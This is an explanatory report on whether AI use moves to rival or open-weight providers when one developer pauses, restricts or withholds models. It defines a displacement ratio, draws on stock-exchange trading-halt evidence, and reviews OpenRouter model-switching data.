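# Does AI Use Move to Other Providers When One Developer Pauses or Restricts?

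## What displacement means and how it is measured

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes stop training a new model, limit what customers may do with an existing one, leave a country, or withhold a finished system. Users may then wait, do without, or switch to a competitor or to a model that anyone can download and run. *Displacement* is the activity that appears at other providers because one provider restricted it. Most arguments about whether a single company should slow down or turn away business depend on a guess about how much displacement would follow.

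Some of the most prominent warnings against pausing alone come from a developer, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out how it manages catastrophic risk, describes a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The policy adds that this has not happened yet. In a June 2026 statement, reported in The Nightly's *Anthropic urges AI pause, sees risk of losing control* (2026), the company conceded that one lab could pause immediately, but thought that doing so "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation it wanted. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, also expects a lone pause to accomplish little. Axios' *AI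 labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that US labs and policymakers fear a unilateral slowdown would give China the lead. *AI pause will likely backfire*, a GPT-4-era essay, had already argued that a government-imposed pause would push research underground and into countries with looser rules.

There are several independent arguments for restricting anyway. One is that some users will find no acceptable substitute, so total use will fall. Another is that restriction could buy time for safety work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided that developers spent it on alignment, the work of making models behave as intended. However, he was describing a coordinated slowdown, and a delay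 at one company may gain the world very little time. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, favours pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to signal seriousness to China. Yet his group's modelling suggests that Anthropic's six-week postponement of one training run delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate.

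A developer that pauses or restricts use may also hope that competitors will follow. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top" in which responsible practices attract staff and customers, and competitors copy them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* offers some support, reporting that 11 other companies adopted safety frameworks like Anthropic's after it published the first, and that these later informed laws in California, New York and the European Union. But publishing a framework costs far less than giving up revenue, so this is weaker evidence that competitors would copy a pause or withdrawal. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as wanting voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace until the industry has shared safety standards.

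### What a developer can restrict, and what can move

A *training pause* delays or stops work on the next model. A *usage limit* leaves a model on sale but bars certain uses or users, or caps how much each customer can use it. A *market exit* means the provider stops serving a country or a class of customer. *Withholding* keeps a finished model, or one of its abilities, from general release.

These acts affect different things. *Use* is the work that models do, which providers count in requests or in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. *Customers* are accounts and contracts. The *development lead* is the time by which one developer's best model is ahead of another's. A company can keep every customer but lose half its use if those customers send requests elsewhere. It can also lose its lead while its use and its number of customers are still growing.

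Anthropic's postponement of its next training run from November 2026 to January 2027 shows why the distinction matters. The company's current models stayed on sale (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*), so customers had no immediate reason to switch providers. But the delay could reduce Anthropic's lead over its rivals. Amodei wrote that US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (copied to the forum LessWrong by StanislavKrym, 2026, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Six weeks is a fair part of such a lead, and customers might switch later if a rival's next model turns out better.

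In a market exit, by contrast, the developer loses use and customers at once, but its lead shrinks only if the lost revenue would have paid for research. Withholding is harder to classify because nobody has yet used what is withheld, so there is no existing use to lose. The useful measure in that case is the capability lag, the time until a rival or a downloadable model can do the same.

A lead is also relative, which makes the word "displacement" ambiguous. If the leader pauses for six weeks, its lead shrinks by six weeks even if no rival changes anything. Displacement in the strict sense would require rivals to do more than they otherwise would, for instance by hiring the leader's researchers or starting a training run earlier. Amodei accepts that being ahead "also accelerates the field", and if he is right, rivals may instead do less when the leader slows down.

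### The displacement ratio

For use, and with some care for customers, a single number expresses the size of the effect. The *displacement ratio*, D, is the activity that other providers gain because of a restriction, divided by the activity that the restricting provider loses because of it:

D = (gain at all other providers) / (loss at the restricting provider)

D is 0 if all the lost activity disappears and 1 if all of it moves to other providers. It is modeled on the diversion ratio from merger economics, which is the share of one product's lost demand that goes to a particular rival product. *Diversion and the Use of Second-Choice Data* (2022), a presentation at a US Federal Trade Commission conference, gives the formula as the rise in the rival's sales divided by the fall in the first product's sales, where the same intervention causes both. D instead adds up the gains of all other providers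 and measures the loss across all of the developer's products, so a user who switches to an older model from the same developer does not count as lost.

If the restricting provider loses R units of use, others gain DR units, and total use falls by R − DR, or R(1 − D). That is good news only if the units that moved do no more damage in their new home. Suppose that each unit of use causes harm *a* at the restricting provider and harm *b* at the destination. The restriction takes away harm of aR and adds harm of bDR, so that:

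change in harm = R(Db − a)

The result is negative, meaning that harm falls, only when D is below a/b.

If R = 100, D = 0.6 and a = 1, 40 units of use stop and 60 move to other providers. The original 100 units caused harm of 100. If b is 1.5, the 60 units that move cause harm of 90, so harm falls by 10. If b is 2, they cause harm of 120, so harm rises by 20. These numbers are illustrative and don't describe any actual provider. The table keeps R = 100 and a = 1 and varies the rest.

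| Harm per unit at the destination (b) | Change in harm, D = 0.3 | Change in harm, D = 0.6 | Change in harm, D = 0.9 | Break-even D (a/b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −70 | −40 | −10 | 1 |
| 1.5 | −55 | −10 | +35 | 0.67 |
| 2 | −40 | +20 | +80 | 0.5 |

A high D alone is therefore not enough for a restriction to increase total harm. If the new provider is as careful as the one users left, harm falls whenever D is below 1. Predicting a net increase means assuming both that much of the use will move and that it will do clearly more damage at the new provider.

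An average D can mislead, because the people most determined to misuse a model may also be the most willing to look for another. Suppose a company bars an activity with 90 units of harmless use and 10 of dangerous use. If 30% of the harmless use and 90% of the dangerous use move elsewhere, then 36 of the 100 units move. D is 0.36 overall but 0.9 for the dangerous use. For a restriction aimed at misuse, the relevant figure is D for the misuse, which is usually harder to observe than the overall D.

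The formula also holds rivals' conduct fixed, whereas the argument about setting an example is that a restriction can change it. In the case where harm rose by 20, other providers might already handle 400 units of their own at a harm of 2 each. If the restriction leads them to tighten their safeguards slightly, so that b drops to 1.95, those 400 units cause 20 less harm and the 60 displaced units cause 117 instead of 120. Overall harm then falls by 3. If they instead loosen their safeguards so that b rises to 2.05, overall harm rises by 43. Small changes in rivals' behavior can outweigh the displacement itself because they affect all the use that rivals already have. The formula also ignores the benefits of the use that vanished, which a complete accounting would subtract.

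### What makes it easy to move

*Multi-homing* means using several providers at the same time. Asoni, Farronato and colleagues (2025), in *Contested Ground*, surveyed business leaders and found that 80.4% of 281 respondents worked in organisations that used more than one underlying model; 38.4% reported four or more. The respondents came from the mailing list of a Harvard institute for digital research, and only 0.5% of the people on it took part, so enthusiasts may well be over-represented. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, examined usage records for large language models and found that two popular coding tools and two chat applications each drew on a mix of models. An organisation that already uses several providers can move its use by changing a setting, without signing a new contract or closing an old account. However, Fradkin suggests that different models suit different jobs, in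 which case the remaining models would be poor substitutes for one that was lost.

A *router* is a service that sends requests to many models through one connection and can switch between them. OpenRouter, the marketplace that Fradkin studied, gives software developers access to hundreds of models in a standard format and lets them name a fallback for when their first choice is unavailable. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an experiment that put language models through an economics exam, explains that OpenRouter forwards each call to one of several independent companies that host the model, and by default spreads calls across them. Customers can override this by listing hosts to avoid or the only hosts to use. If a customer has already set a fallback, use can move as soon as a model is withdrawn, without anyone making a new decision.

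Long conversations are less likely to move, because providers store a processed copy of earlier text in a cache and charge much less for reading it again, whereas a new provider must process the whole history from scratch. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) describes a test that sent identical histories to a DeepSeek model with a full cache and a Qwen model with an empty one. The Qwen model's ordinary input price was about 20 times the DeepSeek model's price for cached text, but 44% to 47% lower than its price for uncached text. For this pair, the cache therefore accounted for the entire price disadvantage of switching. A cache can only discourage switching while the old provider still serves the user, which is a reason to expect less movement under a partial limit than after a complete exit.

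An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are available for anyone to download and run. Its developer cannot recall it. Many companies host the same model, so the departure of one host need not interrupt supply. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) repeated its measurements of such hosts 13 and 43 days after the first round. In one case the preferred host had gone, and the route shifted to another host of the same model. Competition among hosts can also make these models cheap. For about 1.5 million requests to one Qwen model, *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) puts the cost of choosing among hosts at 37.8% below the official price, though it did not establish that the cheaper hosts matched the official service in quality. Users can therefore still move to open-weight models however many companies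 restrict their own. Anyone running an open-weight model can also remove its safeguards, so *b* may be highest for these models.

### What a credible estimate needs

Both parts of D depend on what would have happened without the restriction, which nobody can observe. Economists face the same problem when they study how shoppers switch between products. *Empirical Properties of Diversion Ratios* (Conlon and Mortimer, 2021) shows how to obtain diversion from changes in price, quality or the range of products on offer. Withdrawing an AI model changes the range of products. *Product removal*, a marketing study, uses products that disappeared permanently from store shelves and needs only each store's total sales. This is encouraging for AI, because outsiders rarely see more than totals.

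Totals need to be compared with those of a *comparison group*, a similar group that the restriction did not affect. *Consumer Responses to "Favorite" Product Removal*, a study of drinks machines at Tokyo train stations, used synthetic difference-in-differences. This method builds a weighted mix of unaffected cases whose earlier sales moved like those of the affected ones, then compares how sales in the two groups changed afterwards. Rival AI providers cannot serve as the unaffected group, because users may have moved to them. A better comparison is the same rivals' business in countries, or among customers, that the restriction does not affect.

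The estimate also needs a *window* that covers time before and after the event and starts early enough to show the prior trend. Fradkin gives two conditions for studying model launches that also apply to withdrawals: no other event of similar size should occur in the same period, and the event itself should not bring people to the platform or drive them away. A withdrawal may easily break the second condition if customers leave the router and sign up with a rival directly.

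The most common mistake is failing to account for growth. Daily volume on OpenRouter rose from around 50 billion tokens to over 250 billion between January and April 2025, and growth at that rate adds about 28% in two weeks. Suppose that a provider handling 100 units a day shuts down, and a rival goes from 200 to 280 over the next two weeks. Dividing the rival's gain of 80 by the closed provider's 100 gives a D of 0.8. But if both had been growing at the platform's rate, then without the shutdown the rival would have reached about 257 and the closed provider about 128. The rival's additional gain is therefore 23, and dividing that by 128 gives a corrected D of 0.18.

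Researchers should keep measuring after the restriction ends, to see whether users return. Suppose a ten-day halt moves 60 units of use a day to a rival, for a total of 600. If a third of that daily use stays with the rival for another 90 days, because customers have rebuilt their software around it, a further 1,800 units move after the halt is over, and a study that stopped on the tenth day would miss three-quarters of the total.

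Finally, measuring displacement requires *data on destinations*. The Tokyo study found that buyers who lost a favourite drink also turned to other machines, which sales at the original machine alone would not have shown. Studies of AI often use counts of new accounts or app downloads instead, and these tend to overstate displacement, because a person who signs up with a rival may send it three questions and go back, or may keep using both. Token counts are better, but they are not directly comparable across models, which split text differently. In the caching experiment, the Qwen model turned the same 100,000-token history into 1.38 times as many tokens as the DeepSeek model did. If 60% of the work moved from the DeepSeek model to the Qwen model, raw token counts would put D at about 0.83 rather than 0.6.

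Other use does not appear in the available records. OpenRouter's figures omit what people do in the developers' own applications, such as ChatGPT, and they over-represent programming and role-play. Use on private hardware is even harder to measure, because people who run open-weight models on their own machines do not have to report it, and download counts do not show how often a model is run. Omitting this private use makes D look smaller than it is, and private hardware is the destination with the fewest safeguards.

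## Trading halts: when one stock exchange stops and others stay open

Stock exchanges halt trading in individual shares thousands of times a year, often while the same shares keep trading on rival venues. Every trade leaves a time-stamped record, so economists can measure how much trading moves elsewhere far more precisely than they can measure shifts among AI providers. These halts come from *circuit breakers*, rules that stop or limit trading after a large price move.

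### One share, several venues

Investors can often trade a company's shares on venues other than the exchange that lists them. In November 2007, European Union rules exposed the established exchanges to competition from *multilateral trading facilities*, electronic venues that trade shares listed elsewhere. At the start of 2011, Deutsche Börse's trading system, Xetra, handled 69% of trading in the 30 companies of Germany's DAX index. That had fallen to 61.5% by late 2015, when three newer venues, Chi-X, Turquoise and Bats, handled nearly all the rest. These figures exclude private deals and trades in *dark pools*, venues that hide orders until they execute. A share is the same wherever an investor buys it, so these venues should be much closer substitutes than any two AI models.

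Each venue keeps an order book, a list of offers to buy and sell, and normally matches these offers continuously. The *spread* is the gap between the best buying and selling prices, and is a cost of trading. The *depth* is the amount on offer close to those prices. The *reference venue* is the one whose prices others follow, usually the exchange where the company listed. The smaller markets that trade the same share are *satellite venues*.

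Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues (2020), in *Market impacts of circuit breakers*, a working paper of the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), describe how a circuit breaker typically works on European exchanges:

1. An incoming order would trade at a price outside a permitted range.
2. The exchange rejects the order, or executes only part of it, and stops continuous trading in that share.
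3. An auction opens. Traders enter, change and cancel orders, but nothing executes yet.
4. After a short and partly random interval, the exchange sets the single price at which the most shares can change hands, and executes the matching orders at that price. If the price would still fall outside the range, the exchange extends the auction.
5. Continuous trading resumes.

*Catching a falling knife*, a 2017 analysis by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, gives the London Stock Exchange's limits for the largest companies. Trading halts for five minutes if an order would trade more than 3% away from the last trade, or more than 8% from the price set in the last auction. Xetra's halts last two minutes plus a random extension of up to 30 seconds, and halts on most European venues average about four minutes.

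The halted exchange still accepts orders throughout the auction, so a trader who stays gets a delayed trade at a price not yet known. This is a milder restriction than refusing the order.

### The prediction and the Frankfurt test

In 1994 the economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam published a model of a trading halt that applies only to the dominant market. In the model, traders who still want to trade switch to a smaller satellite market, where there are fewer orders to absorb their trades. Their trades move prices more, so the volatility that the halt was meant to calm reappears there. On this view, a circuit breaker works only if every venue applies it at the same time. AI developers say something similar about pausing alone.

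Clapham, Gomber and Panz, in *Coordination of Circuit Breakers?*, a 2017 working paper from Goethe University Frankfurt, tested the prediction on DAX shares. They identified 3,048 halts on Xetra between January 2011 and September 2015 and kept 2,337 after dropping those that fell close to a scheduled auction, overlapped with another halt or had faulty data. None of the three satellites had a circuit breaker that interrupted trading, so all stayed open. The table gives averages across the halts; a basis point is a hundredth of one percent.

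| | 15 minutes before | During the halt | 15 minutes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading per minute on Xetra | €0.63m | €0.22m | €0.74m |
| Trading per minute on the three satellites | €0.32m | €0.04m | €0.35m |
| Xetra's share of trading | 66% | 79% | 68% |
| Spread on the satellites (basis points) | 10.0 | 41.0 | 10.9 |
| Depth on the satellites | €0.29m | €0.05m | €0.25m |

Trading on the satellites fell by 86%, more than the 64% fall on Xetra. Prices there also fluctuated 36% less, so the volatility did not spill over either. Trading fell by about €0.28 million a minute on the satellites and €0.41 million on Xetra, which makes the displacement ratio, D, roughly −0.7. A negative D means that the restriction reduced activity at the other providers as well.

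That figure assumes that, without the halt, trading would have continued at the pace of the 15 minutes before it. Trading is unusually heavy just before a halt, so the figure may overstate the fall. But even if normal trading were only half as heavy as in those 15 minutes, the satellites' volume would still have fallen by three-quarters.

Clapham and his co-authors then asked which shares concentrated most on Xetra. They measured how widely trading in a share spreads across venues with the formula

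fragmentation = 1 / (sum of the squared market shares)

This measure of fragmentation is 1 if one venue has all the trading and 4 if four venues share it equally. It is about 2.0 with the average market shares before a halt (66%, 22%, 7% and 5%) and about 1.5 with those during a halt (79%, 15%, 3% and 3%). A regression that controlled for the stock, the year and market conditions found that for each additional point of fragmentation in normal times, a stock's fragmentation fell by a further 0.39 to 0.51 points during the halt. The authors call this counter-intuitive, since traders with more alternatives might be expected to use them. But part of the effect is probably mechanical, because if satellite trading falls almost to nothing in every case, fragmentation drops more for stocks that normally trade more on satellites.

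The drop also tended to be larger where high-frequency trading was heavier, a link that was statistically significant in three of the four versions of the regression. High-frequency firms trade by computer within fractions of a second, and many profit from small price differences between venues by buying on one and selling on the other. They cannot do this when the main venue stops executing trades. These firms also post many of the offers that other traders trade against, so few offers remain when they leave a satellite.

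Trading shifted less towards Xetra on days when many shares were halted at once. Clapham and colleagues suggest that traders depend less on Xetra's price on those days because they can assess market-wide news more easily than a sudden halt in one company's shares.

### Wider European evidence, and an exception

Guillaumie and colleagues covered far more of Europe over a shorter period. In a sample of 10,000 financial instruments, they found 8,896 halts on 20 venues between April and December 2016 and analysed 4,250 of them. They removed halts that came within ten minutes of another on the same share, so their main results leave out some of the moments of greatest market stress. They also had no comparison group of similar shares without halts.

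When the reference venue halted, traders on the satellites cancelled more orders than they placed. The typical spread there widened from 40 to 110 basis points, and volatility fell by 70%. The authors call this a "hidden" circuit breaker, since the satellites were open but investors waited for the auction price. A further test supports that reading. It measured what share of the later price, after removing the part that earlier movements predicted, could be explained by price changes during the halt. The share was 23% on the halted reference venue and 24% on the satellites, which suggests that continuous trading revealed almost nothing beyond what the auction did.

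The working paper also examined the reverse case, in which a satellite halted and the reference venue stayed open. New orders at the reference venue rose by 28%, then fell by half on average once the satellite reopened. Spreads there did not change. So traders do move within minutes when the venue that stays open is the one they trust for prices. Calculating D from the 28% rise would also require the number of orders the satellite lost.

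The FCA studied trading halts during severe price falls in London. From 397 halts in the shares of large and medium-sized companies between January 2014 and June 2015, it selected 51 that followed a price drop, did not stem from company news, and were not close to the opening or closing auction. During the five-minute auctions, trading on other venues largely stopped, apart from small trades by high-frequency firms on Chi-X. Large investment banks mostly waited for the auction and then traded in volume. Trading in dark pools stopped altogether because they take their prices from the London exchange. The sample is small and contains no price rises, but the FCA could see which type of firm made each trade, so it could tell that the banks were waiting rather than trading somewhere out of view.

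Older American research found the opposite. Clapham and colleagues summarise a 2011 paper by Chakrabarty, Corwin and Panayides, which studied delayed openings at the New York Stock Exchange between 2002 and 2005, when other venues were already trading. Volume on those venues rose significantly, which is the displacement the 1994 model predicts. Their prices were informative, but trading there was extremely expensive and volatile. The negative D of the European halts therefore reflects how European share trading works, and it may not hold in every market where one venue is dominant.

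### When an exchange fails for hours

Traders may wait out a circuit breaker only because it ends soon. Technical failures help test that explanation, because they last much longer and nobody knows when they will end. Degryse, Hagströmer and Landsberg (2025), in *Market Fragmentation*, studied 12 failures of European listing exchanges between 2018 and 2024. The outages lasted from one hour to just over five, with a median of about three. They matched each of 1,253 affected shares to one of similar size and fragmentation in another country, whose exchange was working normally. The European studies of circuit breakers lacked this kind of comparison group.

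Turnover in the affected shares, across all the venues in the study, fell by 96%, from about €12 billion to €0.5 billion. Quoted spreads widened from 13 basis points to around 140. Listing exchanges normally handle between 40% and 62% of this trading. If the failed exchanges normally handled 60%, turnover on the other venues would have fallen from about €4.9 billion to €0.5 billion, instead of rising by the €7.4 billion displaced from the failed exchanges. On that assumption, D would be about −0.6.

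Much of the lost trading was postponed. Turnover for the whole day was €20.7 billion, compared with €25.4 billion on a normal day. If the two sets of figures cover the same trades, roughly 60% of the trading lost during the outage took place later the same day, and the rest did not happen that day.

Degryse and colleagues found that shares that normally did at least 22% of their trading on one satellite fared no better than others, although they had expected shares with good alternatives to cope better. Spreads widened most for shares in which traders often used several venues within ten milliseconds, a sign of automatic order routing. Such traders are the stock-market equivalent of AI customers who use a router. The researchers attribute the wider spreads to the routing software taking data from the listing exchange and shutting down when that data stops.

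Optiver's *Building resilience in EU equity markets* lists further obstacles. Optiver is a market maker, which earns money by continuously offering to buy and sell, so it benefits when trading continues. It says that many trading programs peg their orders to the listing exchange's best price, and that some brokers have no connection to the other venues or cannot settle trades made there. It adds that because trading has always stopped in past outages, firms program their systems to withdraw at once, which causes trading to stop again.

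Software and law are only part of the explanation. Two findings suggest that traders were also unwilling to deal without a price they trusted. Very large trades have no legal tie to the listing exchange's price, yet during the outages they fell from about €263,000 a minute to nothing for most of the time. Spreads also widened much more when the failure prevented the exchange from setting an opening price, which left traders with no common starting point for the day.

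For example, Euronext, which runs the Paris, Amsterdam, Brussels, Lisbon and Dublin exchanges, halted trading at 9:48 a.m. on 19 October 2020 because of a fault in another company's software. It stayed closed for nearly half the day, but according to Optiver its share of the day's trading fell less than that would suggest, because trading in shares listed there dropped on every venue. Two weeks later, Huw Jones of Reuters reported that banks and asset managers were asking for an orderly way to switch venues during long outages. The *Joint statement on equity market outages* from AFME, the banks' trade association, says exchanges have since made significant progress in adopting common procedures, but two of the 12 outages, both at the Swiss exchange, came after regulators published their expectations in May 2023.

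Mondo Visione's *BATS Europe Study* (2010) reports on a white paper by BATS, which operated a rival venue. BATS found that the alternative venues did offer enough liquidity for regular trading during a Euronext failure that October. The later data on 12 outages are more persuasive, because BATS stood to gain from its conclusion and studied only one outage.

American outages disrupt trading much less than European ones. A study of a New York Stock Exchange malfunction in July 2015, cited by Degryse and colleagues, found that the cost of trading rose by only 17%, against 110% in their European sample. US rules push brokers to connect to every exchange. The US also combines data from all venues in one feed, so traders can still see a market price when one exchange is down, as an interviewee explains in Marketplace's *When stock exchanges malfunction, what keeps total chaos from taking hold?*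 (2020). Activity moves more easily where the price does not depend on a single provider. The same arrangement would let traders avoid a halt at one exchange by trading on another, so the US has a stronger reason than Europe to apply its halts to every exchange.

### Halts on every venue: the United States

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index fell by 9% within ten minutes and quickly rebounded. Subrahmanyam (2012), in *Harmonized circuit breakers*, blames a single large order that briefly panicked the market. The US had a market-wide circuit breaker, but it required a 10% fall, so it never took effect. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in many shares under its own rule, while other venues had no such rule and kept trading. The exchanges later cancelled many legitimate trades. Subrahmanyam thinks these cancellations would not have happened if a circuit breaker had been in effect.

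Regulators first introduced a five-minute halt for any share that moved 10% within five minutes. In May 2012 they approved its replacement, the *limit up-limit down* rule, which sets a price band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes. The band is 5%, 10% or 20% for most shares and wider for very cheap ones, and it doubles near the opening and close. If a share has an average price of $100 and a 5% band, no venue may trade it below $95 or above $105. If the best quotes in the national market stay at one of those limits for 15 seconds, trading in the share stops on every venue for five minutes.

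Guillaumie and colleagues describe a separate rule that covers the whole market and depends on how far the S&P 500 has fallen since the previous day's close. A fall of 7% stops all share trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13% does so again, if it happens before 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% at any time ends trading for the day. The 7% halt took effect four times as the COVID-19 pandemic spread, on March 9, 12, 16 and 18, 2020. Each time, trading resumed after 15 minutes and the index did not reach the 13% level that day. Because every US share venue was closed during these halts, none could gain trading from another's halt.

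### What a coordinated halt requires

The American system depends on four things that Europe had only in part.

All US trading venues halt trading at the same published triggers. European exchanges set their own, and only about half of those that Guillaumie and colleagues examined disclose them. Publishing a trigger may lead people to rush to act before it takes effect. On 1 January 2016, China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Both limits were reached on 4 January. On 7 January the market closed within 30 minutes of opening, and the regulator suspended the rule that evening. One explanation is that investors hurried to sell while they still could. The evidence is mixed, since a study of the staggered introduction of US circuit breakers found no such rush.

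The limit up-limit down rule works because a shared price feed gives all venues the same best prices at the same moment. Without it, one exchange could detect a breach that another misses, and they would halt at different times or not at all.

A halt has to cover every venue, because a single open one could attract the orders that all the others turn away. It also has to cover close substitutes, which is harder. Guillaumie and colleagues cite research on US halts which found that trading and volatility increased in similar shares that were still open. Investors can also get around a halt in shares by trading futures contracts, which let them bet on the price of a share or an index.

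A US exchange cannot legally opt out of the halts to win business. EU law requires each venue to be able to halt or constrain trading after a significant price move, but leaves venues considerable freedom over when to do so and for how long.

AI developers have no comparable system, although some proposed agreements would supply parts of one.

More of the trading venues surveyed in 2016 favoured coordinating circuit breakers across venues than actually did so. *Circuit Breakers*, by Clapham, Gomber and colleagues, reports the survey, which was conducted worldwide with the industry's global association between April and June. Of the 72 venues contacted, 44 replied, and 38 of those had circuit breakers. Of the 29 that answered a question about coordination across venues, 20 were in favour, five were against and four were undecided. Only 12 venues, or 32% of those with circuit breakers, coordinated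 them with another venue, and always with exchanges in the same country or with historical or geographical ties. Regulators initiated six of these arrangements and the exchanges themselves initiated the other six, so exchanges do sometimes coordinate voluntarily, at least with neighbours.

The coordination was also fairly simple. All 11 venues that gave details shared that a halt had begun, ten shared its exact start and end times, and eight shared any extension.

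Supporters of common rules mainly wanted to protect investors and stop volatility from spreading. Of the 24 venues in favour or undecided, 16 thought consistent rules would create a level playing field. Of the nine against or undecided, eight wanted each market to resolve its own imbalances, five expected technical problems, and four said traders' behaviour already coordinated the markets. Two strong opponents added that exchanges compete partly on the quality of their circuit breakers, and that common rules would remove the incentive to improve them.

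The European evidence gives considerable support to that last group of four. On 24 June 2016, the day after the UK voted to leave the European Union, European venues halted trading in individual shares more than 1,000 times, with each venue following its own rules, and Guillaumie and colleagues report no market-wide problem. The Frankfurt researchers also conclude that coordination is unnecessary as long as traders agree on one dominant venue, but warn that this could change if trading fragments further.

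### How far the comparison with AI holds

European trading halts encourage traders to wait because the halted exchange sets the price that everyone else uses and because traders expect it to reopen within minutes. The price seems to matter more than the expectation of a quick reopening, since trading elsewhere also vanished when exchanges were down for hours. But even the longest outage ended the same day, so this evidence doesn't show what traders would do if the exchange that sets the price closed for a month.

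No AI provider has a role like the reference venue's. A programmer whose usual model is unavailable can ask another one to fix a bug, then run the code to see whether it works, without needing anything from the missing model. The programmer also doesn't need other people to be using the new model at the same time, whereas a seller of shares needs a buyer. The routing software that failed in the European outages needed data from the exchange that was down, but an AI router can send a request to a fallback model without any information from the first one.

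In these respects, an AI provider that restricts use is more like a halted satellite, and orders did move when satellites halted. The American outage of 2015 is also a reasonable comparison, because shared data and connections let trading continue elsewhere. Neither case gives a number that applies to AI. AI users would probably move more slowly than traders did in those cases, because models differ while shares are identical on every venue.

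Some AI users depend on a single provider in weaker ways. A company may have tuned its prompts and tests to one model, and would rather wait an hour than check whether another gives acceptable results. A developer that uses a rival's model to produce training data or grade its own model's answers would lose an input it needs if the rival withdrew. This developer's position is closer to that of a satellite exchange that loses its reference price, because the restriction would slow a competitor down.

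AI users are more likely to have an expected return of service to wait for than a reference price. They can expect service back after a brief outage, or when a usage cap resets after a few hours. People whose work is not urgent may well wait, but a company that uses a model to answer its customers will look for a substitute immediately. A withdrawal with no announced end is uncertain in the way an exchange failure is, but users have no missing price to wait for and have more reason to switch as the days pass.

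An indefinite ban on certain uses has neither feature, nor does a permanent exit from a country or the withholding of a new capability. When a developer withholds a capability, rivals can work on the same capability without access to the withheld model, and they may not know when it will be released.

When a developer pauses training until a fixed date, rivals can expect it to resume, as traders expect a halted exchange to reopen, but rivals have an incentive to keep training rather than wait. Traders risk paying a bad price if they deal during a halt and usually lose little by waiting a few minutes, whereas a rival developer gains ground by training during the pause. A leading developer whose results show others which methods work would have some of the influence of a reference venue, but over months, and rivals could continue their own research in the meantime.

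## What marketplace data show about switching between models

The marketplace OpenRouter publishes how many tokens each model handles every day, the nearest equivalent in AI to a stock exchange's trading records. Because rival models appear in the same records, outsiders can check whether one model's use falls as another's rises.

OpenRouter handles only a small part of the world's AI use, about 2% of monthly token consumption according to *AI Premium*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) describes its customers as mainly app developers, disproportionately young and at start-ups, and reports that nearly half of their recent use was programming. In spending data from the finance company Ramp, only 6.1% of businesses that spent money on AI in July 2026 paid for a platform that serves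 many models (Fortune, 2026).

### What new releases take from existing models

Fradkin recorded the daily use of 249 models from 11 January to 11 April 2025 and examined three major releases. He plotted each new model's use beside that of its likely competitors. If customers treat the models as substitutes, use of the competitors should fall as use of the new model rises. Customers adopted all three new models quickly, and use levelled off within a few weeks. But the releases differed in where that use came from.

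None of the three model releases described here visibly took use from another company. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell, while use of models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Meta showed no obvious change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and cheap, soon had more use than any of the models Fradkin compared it with, but use of those models did not decline at the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro also grew without an obvious effect on other models. Fradkin interprets these patterns as evidence that Google's releases enlarged the market, whereas Anthropic's mostly replaced its own older model.

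The later study by Demirer and colleagues, which supersedes Fradkin's, compared six releases over the 20 days before and after each launch.

| New model | What happened to other leading models |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell almost one for one; others barely changed |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell by a similar amount but kept substantial use |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No clear fall; total use on the platform grew |
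| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little or no visible fall |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped growing, with no sudden break |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | No change in the others' trends |

A coding model from Elon Musk's company xAI won a large market share within a week, partly because a popular coding app offered it free. Google's and Anthropic's market shares fell, but use of their leading models stayed on trend. Market shares alone would have made xAI's growth look like users switching from Google and Anthropic.

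These comparisons could also miss switching. At the platform's growth rate in early 2025, a model whose use stayed flat for two weeks would end up 22% below trend but look unaffected on a chart. Use of DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet flattened after Gemini 2.5 Pro arrived, which may be an example of such switching.

### How many models customers really use

Fradkin measured multi-homing (the use of several models) by app. For each model, OpenRouter lists the 20 public apps that use it most, and he combined these lists to see which models four popular apps used. The two coding apps among them used Claude 3.7 Sonnet most and Gemini 2.5 Pro second most, and also made substantial use of DeepSeek and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

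But an app can appear to multi-home even if none of its users do, for example if half of them only ever choose Claude and the other half only Gemini. The mix shows that users who lose one model can pick another from the same menu, but not that they would find the replacement acceptable.

Demirer and colleagues tracked individual firms using data from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Between mid-2023 and mid-2025, the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% to nearly 50%. Most of those firms still relied on a single model for more than 90% of their use, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of experimentation. However, most of the leading closed models that Azure sold at that time were OpenAI's. A firm that used one model on Azure and also bought Claude from Amazon would be counted as using a single model. A firm that used two OpenAI models would be counted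 as using more than one, even though OpenAI could withdraw both.

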